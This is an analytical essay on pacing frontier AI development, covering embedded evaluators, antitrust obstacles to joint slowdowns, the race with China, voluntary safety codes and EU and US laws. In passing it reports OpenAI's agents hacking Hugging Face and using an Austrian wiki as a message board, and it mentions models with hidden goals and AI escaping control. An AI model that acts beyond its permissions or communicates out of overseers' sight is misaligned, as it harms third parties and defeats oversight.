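If a company promises not to use its newest model for AI research for 60 days, its rivals cannot tell whether it keeps the promise, because they see only the products it releases. A reviewer who relies on material from the company can check only somewhat better. For a review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. Such access can reveal a great deal if the company is honest, but a dishonest company could withhold a document showing that it broke its promise.

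Amodei proposes giving a team of outsiders, such as METR, ongoing "employee-like" access to an AI company. The team would verify that the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. An evaluator could check records of which models worked on which projects, or ask an engineer what the new model did last week. To cheat, the company would have to deceive evaluators working among its staff and need the staff to keep quiet.

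Evaluators who are always present also shorten the time it takes to detect a violation. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so a company on that schedule could break a 60-day promise and be using the results before its next report was due. An evaluator on site might notice within days. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, fast detection matters most when the firms think the technology is only just dangerous enough to be worth pacing.

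A trusted insider can also check evidence that a developer keeps secret. Competitors would not need to see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's October assessment if they trusted an evaluator who had seen it and was free to publish a simple verdict on whether Anthropic had kept its word. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on who pays the evaluators, who can dismiss them and what they may publish.

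An evaluator that works inside several rival developers would also be an attractive target for spies. METR has disclosed two security incidents from 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it would hold much more valuable secrets if its staff were embedded across the industry.

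By November, according to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. But a company can refuse to follow a recommendation, and if it admits no evaluators, its rivals have to guess how fast it is progressing.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. Such penalties may matter less among companies that all want to cooperate, because they can respond to a reported breach by speeding up themselves. But Karpf is right about a company that wants to race anyway, since an evaluator can expose a broken promise but cannot make a company promise anything in the first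 place.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree on a speed

American companies that take the second step together could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

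Courts might not accept safety as a defense in an antitrust case. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead allows that judges might treat AI more leniently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside the market. Even so, a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy.

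The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others then stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal pact carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still halt another's product.

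Commitments, inspections and consequences for defectors help a pact survive cheating, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that the pact exists. A unilateral pause therefore carries the least legal risk, though Felstead and Anthropic both think it would achieve little. A conditional commitment is riskier, because a company that offers to slow down if its rivals do is inviting them to agree.

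Little more than a week after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI down. Stan reports that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Several executives' praise for the same essay is weak evidence of an agreement. But OpenAI had also just disclosed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Yildirim's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026). Joint safety work is not an agreement about speed, though a court may have to distinguish the two.

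Official guidance could reduce the uncertainty. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors in February 2026. The Mercatus Center, a pro-market research centre at George Mason University, welcomed the inquiry and argued that collaboration can strengthen competition. The center would judge each case by whether the firms are likely to harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. A limit on the speed of AI progress might restrict output and suppress innovation.

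Guidance on AI safety was still missing in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) called for it. Most of the antitrust experts who contributed opposed a formal exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. The letter would reassure companies about federal prosecutors but would not stop consumers or states from suing.

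In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks existing law already gives the companies more room to work together on safety than the argument over a waiver suggests. That is probably truer of shared testing than of a shared limit on how fast they develop AI.

The companies have had little success in getting an antitrust exemption. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill, ahead of further negotiations (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). After Amodei's essay, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and noted that President Trump would set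 federal AI policy. The administration later called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Felstead prefers a law that would make every frontier developer stop at specified thresholds. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. A law would also bind domestic companies that refuse to cooperate, whereas an exemption would only permit willing companies to do so.

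### China and the length of the lead

Amodei acknowledges that a U.S. law would not bind Chinese developers, and he limits his proposal accordingly. He argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them and endanger national security.

The American companies' lead limits their total delay, and a gentler slowdown only spreads that delay over a longer period. Suppose they are six months ahead and their Chinese rivals continue as before. If the Americans work at half speed, the lead disappears after 12 months, in which they make six months' progress. If they work at three-quarters speed, it lasts 24 months and they make 18 months' progress. They gain six months of delay either way.

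Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. By his own reasoning, democracies can get that much only if they are at least a year ahead, if China slows down too, or if something else holds China back. China may be held back to some extent without any policy, because a developer that learns by copying the leader's models has less to copy when the leader slows down.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees little reason to assume that the United States would still control it. The answers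 to his questions determine how long democracies can safely delay. If being overtaken for a few months would do little harm, they could slow down by more than their lead.

The third step has at least begun. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can help both governments respond to an accident, but it does not require either to slow down.

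### A wait before the next model

Amodei turned the plan into an outline for US legislation in November. The legislation would require pacing, and it would also require companies to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, accept embedded evaluators, and obey speed limits that keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement. He still opposes a general pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable.

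The speed limit is meant to slow the feedback loop in which each model helps to build a better one. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next. Researchers and evaluators could use that time to look for hidden goals or other faults before the model could pass them on to its successor. Over the six generations that Häggström assumes, the waits would add roughly 12 to 18 months, compared with 12 weeks if each lasted 14 days, as Anthropic's own wait does.

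A company that refused to wait would gain ground with every new model. Suppose developers need 120 days to build each one. In two years a holdout completes six, while a company that waits 60 days between models completes four. The difference in progress would be smaller than that, since the waiting company can keep using its older models for research. But the holdout's newer models would make its research faster, so its lead could grow.

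This is why the proposal needs a law. Few companies could accept a voluntary wait of two or three months if a close rival did not wait. Under a law, a company that refused to wait would face a penalty instead of gaining a lead. Enforcing the law would also require evaluators, because a company can use a model for research without releasing anything. Regulators would have to define "much stronger" carefully, or a developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

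Bills to regulate frontier AI are before Congress, but none has become law. Until one does, a company can ignore the proposed wait without breaking any rule.

### Whose interests a slowdown serves

Critics suspect that the leading companies want regulation because it would protect them from competitors, a problem known as regulatory capture. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. He wrote on the evening Amodei's first essay was published that if they did not, it would show their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

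A uniform speed limit favours whoever is ahead when it starts. Amodei says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that companies could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the offer easier for rivals to accept, but it would appeal to members of a cartel for the same reason.

According to a reply from Anthropic's side in The Code, a newsletter, the company tries to design rules that slow frontier developers and help smaller ones. California's SB 53, an AI safety law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Anthropic would likewise prefer pacing that restrains only the very best models and leaves other developers free to catch up.

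If Anthropic's proposals work this way, they are a poor means of keeping out newcomers. But they also let a holdout close the gap at full speed. Once it reaches the frontier, a law would force it to slow down, but under a voluntary agreement it could carry on and take the lead.

Sacks's test also cannot show whether a company is sincere. A company that only wanted protection would refuse to slow down alone, but so would a sincere company that expected its rivals to overtake it. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence of sincerity, because the company accepted a disadvantage before any law required it to.

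In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the industry should not police itself even if Amodei is sincere, because his moral concerns and his financial interests cannot be aligned. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed how to regulate it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, likewise called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and urged Congress to act (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

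In his November outline, Amodei concedes much of this, since he too wants binding legislation. The remaining disagreement is about who writes it. Legislators can accept his argument that voluntary pacing is fragile when a developer refuses to take part, without accepting his thresholds or his choice of evaluators.

### Has any company slowed down?

OpenAI and Anthropic have announced delays, but no public measurement shows that any company is developing AI more slowly than before the September essay. Anthropic announced its delay only 20 days after telling investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which suggests that it expected to speed up.

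A short delay would be hard to detect from outside. METR has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months, as Felstead notes. At that rate, a model released six weeks late would handle tasks about a fifth shorter than the trend predicts for its release date, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A lasting slowdown would be easier to detect. If progress fell to half its speed, task length would grow less than threefold in a year instead of eightfold.

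Only 12 weeks passed between Amodei's essay and early December. Over that period, task length would grow by about 61% at the old speed and 27% at half speed, and a few model releases would not be enough to reliably tell the two apart. Release dates can also mislead, because a company may hold back a finished model while using it for research. This would look like a slowdown to its customers and rivals but not to an evaluator inside the company.

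## Safety codes that some companies or countries did not sign

Companies can sign a common code while they wait for a law. Frontier developers have had four main voluntary codes to choose from: the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024), the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025), the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (November 2026).

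| Developer | Seoul | EU code | White House | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | One chapter of three | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes | No |
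| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four. Meta signed two, and its chief executive reportedly drafted one of those.

### How many Seoul signers kept their word

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, and four more joined later. The group was unusually broad and included three Chinese developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek, then little known, did not sign, but in December 2024 it signed a separate set of commitments with 16 other Chinese companies.

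Each Seoul signer promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to explain what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. On paper, 20 companies promised to stop in much the same circumstances as Anthropic had promised to. But each company sets its own thresholds, and there is no penalty for breaking the promise or for never making it.

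METR, which keeps a list of AI companies' safety frameworks, counted twelve at the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline. On that count, eight of the 20 signers had not published a framework, the one commitment that outsiders could easily check. Some of the twelve were also late. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said the final version would follow within three months, but it took six.

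Lily Stelling and three colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies risk management, graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from each of the others would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks specified the level of capability at which the company would pause development, which was central to what the companies had promised in Seoul. The criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its word. But the scores suggest that many companies met the deadline with a document that would rarely require them to do anything expensive.

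Companies can also fall short after publishing. Google remained a signatory after 60 British parliamentarians accused it in August 2025 of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety documentation. Anthropic also remained a signatory after it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. That decision is hard to reconcile with the Seoul wording, although a company can stay within that wording by redefining what it considers intolerable.

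A signer that does not comply affects cooperation much as a holdout does, since both avoid the burden of safety work. It may be worse, because its rivals could mistake it for a partner. The pledges in Han and colleagues' race models needed sanctions for this reason, but nobody has the power to punish a Seoul signer.

### The accord that Zuckerberg drafted

President Trump and the heads or presidents of six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and a committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. The companies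 also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duty. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (2026) notes that it has no penalties or timeline. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign and faced no consequences for that.

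According to the same article, which draws on reporting by Semafor and Politico, Mark Zuckerberg came up with the accord and circulated the draft, and Jensen Huang gathered support among the guests. Earlier that month, they had been the best-known opponents of a joint slowdown. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* quotes the accord: "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Zuckerberg had said almost exactly this when he refused to join the others. The accord does not limit speed, so Meta could sign it without giving up anything it had defended.

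All six companies signed the same text but did not agree on whether anything should follow it. Amodei, who also signed, told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks treated the matter as settled and credited Trump's leadership, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### The Paris Call and its missing signatures

Six weeks later Emmanuel Macron, the French president, hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video. Two government versions of the declaration list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, and states that the declaration is still open to endorsement. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra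 Leone, making nine countries, but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Only the Dutch version includes verification among the urgent priorities.

Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, though *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the US delegation to a summit in New Delhi in February had already announced "the rejection of global governance" in favour of national control over AI. That may explain the American government's absence, but not Google's, since Google had signed the other three codes.

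The Paris text uses stronger verbs for some safety measures than for others. Developers "commit" to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to building mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment is more specific than anything in the White House accord, and it covers models the public never sees. Developers also commit to supporting independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a company that admits no evaluators can argue that none were appropriate. They merely "acknowledge" the danger of people removing the safeguards from open models, and "recognize" the importance of good internal governance.

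Signers also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This promise requires little where a government has set no standards. The declaration sets no common risk limits or penalties, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it is too weak.

### Refusing the EU code without escaping the law

The EU code, unlike the other three, is backed by a law, the AI Act. Anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must document it, give information to companies that build on it and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Following the code is one way to meet these duties. It has three chapters,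 on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the third applies only to developers of the most powerful models.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signers. By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Companies can withdraw at any time, but some of the names may have disappeared for more ordinary reasons. Every large developer that signed at the start is still listed.

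Meta refused to sign any of the code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed the safety chapter but objected to the other two, calling the copyright rules overreach and the rest harmful to innovation. Meta could also have signed only the safety chapter, so copyright alone can't account for its decision.

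A signer can more easily prove that it obeys the law. The Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it will focus on whether signers follow the code, and would treat those that needed time to carry out every measure as acting in good faith. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, but a signer that does so can no longer use the code as evidence that it complies with the law.

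A company that does not sign the code must tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, what it has done instead and why that satisfies the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the code. Meta, which refused to sign, may therefore still have to work through the code. Companies that do not sign can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models, throughout the models' lifetime, because the AI Office knows less about how these companies work.

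Meta therefore gains fairly little by refusing. It can choose its own methods and dispute the Commission's reading of the law, which might be valuable if it believes the code demands too much. But it still has to meet the Act's requirements, and if it loses that dispute, it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €200 billion, the maximum is €6 billion.

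### What the EU regulator has done

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began. The EU has postponed other parts of the Act, but not the rules for general-purpose models. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the new dates for high-risk uses of AI as December 2027 and August 2028.

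The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). Developers of the most powerful models received extra questions about systemic risk. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

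KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a German report, adds that most of the requests went to companies not already in informal contact with the office. If so, the regulator began with the companies it knew least about, which makes sense when dealing with holdouts. Ignoring a request is risky because the Commission can fine a company for false, incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing access to a model, even if the model is harmless.

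In September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the 11th, after further disclosures about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Before giving such an order, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments. The Commission can then make those commitments binding, which could place legal duties on a reluctant developer.

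The Commission is so far known to have sent requests, run tests and issued warnings, but not to have fined anyone. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the staff of its model evaluation unit at 36, or about one for each company that received a request. The Commission also depends on what companies choose to tell it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's July hack from a company blog post. OpenAI later filed an incident report about another case, in which its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived. The Act requires such reports without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before confirming it in public. OpenAI had signed the code, so a regulator that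 watched only the companies that refused to sign would miss incidents like these.

### State laws and a stalled Congress

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has covered developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

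Before 2026, if a Seoul signer such as xAI or Meta ignored its framework, critics could complain. Now that the company has a legal duty to follow its framework, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law largely lets each developer decide what its framework contains, so a company with a weak framework can comply easily, and one that fears a lawsuit has a reason to make its framework vague.

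New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has similar aims and the same revenue threshold, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Private plaintiffs are also beginning to use these laws. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) describes a class action against OpenAI over the July hack of Hugging Face, an AI platform. The plaintiffs rely mainly on a computer-crime law, but they also cite California's frontier AI law to argue that OpenAI cannot use its agents' autonomy as a defense.

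US senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a five-day delay in correcting a violation would cost more than California's maximum penalty. Like Amodei's outline, the bill would bind companies without their agreement, but its prospects are poor. Trump opposes federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said the solutions in an earlier House report on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology.

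| Code or law | Cost of refusing it | Maximum penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, White House, Paris | None beyond criticism | None beyond criticism |
| EU code | More questions and inspections | The AI Act's fines, if the company also breaks the Act |
| EU AI Act | A company cannot opt out while it sells in the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of the model |
| California SB 53 | A covered company cannot opt out | $1 million per violation |
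| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | A covered company cannot opt out | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Schatz–Warner bill (not law) | A covered company could not opt out | $250,000 per violation per day |

The American fines are small for these companies. A violation that lasted a whole year would cost up to $91 million under the Schatz–Warner bill, while OpenAI was reportedly trying in September to raise at least $30 billion. A fine of $1 million would hardly matter to a developer that expects to win a decisive lead, but losing the European market might. Forced withdrawal from that market is therefore the EU's most serious threat to a company that wants to race.

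### Developers beyond the reach of these laws

Meta and xAI can refuse to sign a code, but they cannot easily avoid these laws, because they have offices, customers and assets in the places that passed them. The EU's law also covers Chinese companies that offer their models to Europeans, though collecting a fine from a company with no property in Europe would be difficult. The Commission could still restrict sales of a model or recall it, but this would do little about copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

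A company can also withdraw from a market over its rules, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Withholding a model protects Europeans from the risks of using it but does not slow its development. Europe's sales rules also would not protect Europeans if an AI system escaped its developer's control in California or Shanghai.

Thresholds exclude other developers. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token of text. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The Commission can still designate a model below the EU's threshold as a systemic risk, but only if it knows enough about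 the model. Because the heaviest duties in California and New York apply only above a revenue threshold, a laboratory funded by investors and with no sales could train a very powerful model and avoid them.

The AI Act also exempts models used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and most research before a model reaches the market. A secret state project to build superintelligence would probably fall entirely outside it. The whistleblower tool that the AI Office launched in August might expose a hidden company that should be supervised, if an employee came forward. These laws give regulators no other good way to find such a company.

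### Do weak codes help?

Zuckerberg defended the White House accord as one "that the whole industry could come to". This defence has some merit, since agreements that ask for less seem to attract more signatories. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that it contained no concrete commitments. The Paris Call, which asks a little more, attracted nine countries at most. The comparison is rough because different governments received different invitations.

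At the same summit, the American delegation endorsed the declaration in the same week that it announced that it rejected global governance. Broad membership can therefore conceal disagreement, since a count of signatures would have included the United States among the cooperators.

When every developer signs a safety code, rivals cannot use signatures to judge who is reliable. Suppose half of all developers would keep a promise to work safely. If all developers sign a code that places no burden on them, a rival's confidence that any signer is reliable stays at 50%. Now suppose 90% of the reliable developers and 30% of the unreliable ones sign a stricter code. A signature then raises the rival's confidence to 75%, and a refusal lowers it to 12.5%. In the race described earlier, a developer needed to be more than 50% confident before cooperating, so it would cooperate with another signer of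 the strict code but not with a signer of the easier one. Real refusals are harder to interpret. xAI's was mostly about copyright, and Microsoft's absence from the White House accord is weak evidence of how carefully it works.

The EU code also suggests that a strict code can attract companies if they will be regulated whether or not they sign. It is the most detailed of the four, yet Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed it. The AI Act would have applied to them anyway, and signing made compliance easier.

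The best argument for weak codes is that they can become strong ones. California now requires the frameworks that companies first promised in Seoul, and the EU's safety chapter requires them of its signers. The White House accord could develop the same way, since its text allows for later laws. But Trump and Sacks have presented it as a reason to let companies police themselves, and it may delay the law that would make its promises binding.

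The Seoul commitments set a date and required a public document, so outsiders could check the result. The White House accord has no deadline, and its audit reports go to the companies' own directors, so outsiders won't be able to make a count like METR's for its six signers unless the companies choose to publish.

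## Offering outsiders safety tools and a share of the benefits

Fines and market bans work only on developers that regulators can find. Inducements from other developers might also influence those nobody knows about. An unknown developer can still use a published safety method, which could make careful work easier. It also has less reason to cut corners if it expects to do tolerably well even when a rival wins.

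### Making careful work cheaper

Safety work requires paying researchers, using compute for tests and monitoring, and spending extra time, and it sometimes makes the product weaker. OpenAI describes its 2026 pause in training and evaluating its most capable models as a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

Free research saves other developers the expense of discovering a method, though they still have to run it. That saving can reduce risk considerably. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues model, a technique that halved the progress teams lose to safety work would have the same effect as doubling m, the range of skill. With five teams, m = 3, e = 1 and no team knowing any team's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster would fall from 40% to zero. These figures were calculated from the model's rules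 and do not come from the paper.

The technique would help even if a holdout ignored it. When a completely safe team races a reckless one at m = 3, the technique would raise the chance of a safe outcome from 22% to 35%, because the safe team would fall less far behind.

Afanasjeva and colleagues proposed a kind of "AI safety helpline" that would give free and anonymous access to safety research to developers that would never join an agreement openly. Callers could keep their names and projects secret, so they would not risk their competitive edge. The researchers also wanted alliances to let newcomers in gradually, starting with matters of little commercial importance, which might give a hidden developer a way to come forward.

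Developers can already read published papers for free and anonymously, but they can't ask follow-up questions. Advisers on a helpline could answer questions, but their advice would be general unless the caller described its system in detail, which a secretive developer would hesitate to do. The advisers couldn't check whether the caller used their advice. Some of it might also help the caller race, since a model that reliably follows instructions is more useful as well as safer.

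No frontier developer is publicly known to run a helpline of this kind, but several organisations give away parts of what one would offer. OpenAI's 2018 Charter predicted that the company would publish less of its research over time but share more about safety. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* argues that frontier laboratories should share safety research with one another. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a Linux Foundation project, shares open models, tools and techniques for defending software and AI agents against attack. These resources do more to protect the agents' surroundings than to change how developers train the agents.

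Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, whose weights anyone can download. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls safe open-weight models public goods because outsiders can inspect and study them. It also acknowledges that a release is irreversible and that open models can be misused, and it favours releasing them in stages. A hidden developer can use an open model as a free starting point as well as a safety tool.

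The company later offered up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on open models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) asks, among other things, whether training can improve a model's skill at defending computers more than at attacking them. If it can, developers could give away more with less danger. A hidden developer could read the results even though it would not apply for a grant.

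### When safer technology invites more risk

Safety research can backfire if it encourages developers to take risks they previously avoided, an effect known as risk compensation. In an invented example, a developer can work slowly or fast, and it cares only about winning with an AI that does not cause a disaster. Slow work wins 40% of the time and carries a 10% risk of disaster, while fast work wins 60% of the time and carries a 50% risk. New research then halves both risks.

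| | Value of slow work | Value of fast work | Choice | Risk of disaster if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36 | 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30 | Slow | 10% |
| After the research | 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 | Fast | 25% |

Each way of working is now twice as safe, but the developer is two and a half times as dangerous if it wins, and it wins more often. It switches to fast work once research has cut both risks by about 23%. Its risk doesn't fall back below 10% until the cut exceeds 80%, so in this example the harm comes from research that is only partly successful.

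*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found the same effect in a model of two states racing for a military or political advantage. Each state gradually learns more about a technology. At any time it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A disaster lowers each state's utility by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's utility by its enmity, e, which is less than 1.

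In one of their examples, e is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, both states deploy it at once. If the risk is above about 20%, both can settle on waiting, and using the weaker version if the state behind catches up. In the model, cutting the risk of a single deployment from 25% to 15% therefore raises the overall chance of disaster from about 4% to about 16%. Stafford and colleagues always assume the states settle on the safest equilibrium available, so bad coordination doesn't explain the increase.

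The effect disappears once both states are deploying their most powerful versions. From then on, every improvement in safety lowers the risk. States reach this point sooner when enmity is high, because they are already willing to take risks. Likewise, a holdout that never takes precautions can't become less careful, so a free safety method that it actually uses can only make it safer. The danger comes from hesitant developers that decide the method makes a half-tested system safe enough. A public release reaches both the holdouts and the hesitant developers.

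Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back results until sharing them would substantially lower the danger, or work on making a less powerful version safe enough to replace the riskier one. Research could also avoid the problem by making careful work faster. In the invented example, if research raised the chance of winning with slow, careful work from 40% to 50% and changed nothing else, the value of working that way would rise to 0.45 and the developer would have no reason to change course.

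None of this shows how often AI developers react this way. In the comments on *Notes on risk compensation*, a forum post about the same logic, its author says the aim was to explain how the effect works, not to argue that it occurs in any particular field. One commenter thinks AI laboratories and their critics disagree mainly about the facts, such as how large the danger is. If so, a laboratory that already thinks the danger is small may barely change its behaviour when a new method reduces the danger further.

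A developer is less tempted to work fast if losing is less bad for it. In the invented example, losing was worth nothing. If losing to a safe rival is instead worth a fraction v of winning, then after the research slow work is worth 0.38 + 0.6v and fast work 0.45 + 0.4v, so the developer prefers slow work once v exceeds 0.35. Its risk if it wins then falls to 5%, as the researchers intended. Stafford and colleagues likewise find that lowering enmity never raises the risk in their model.

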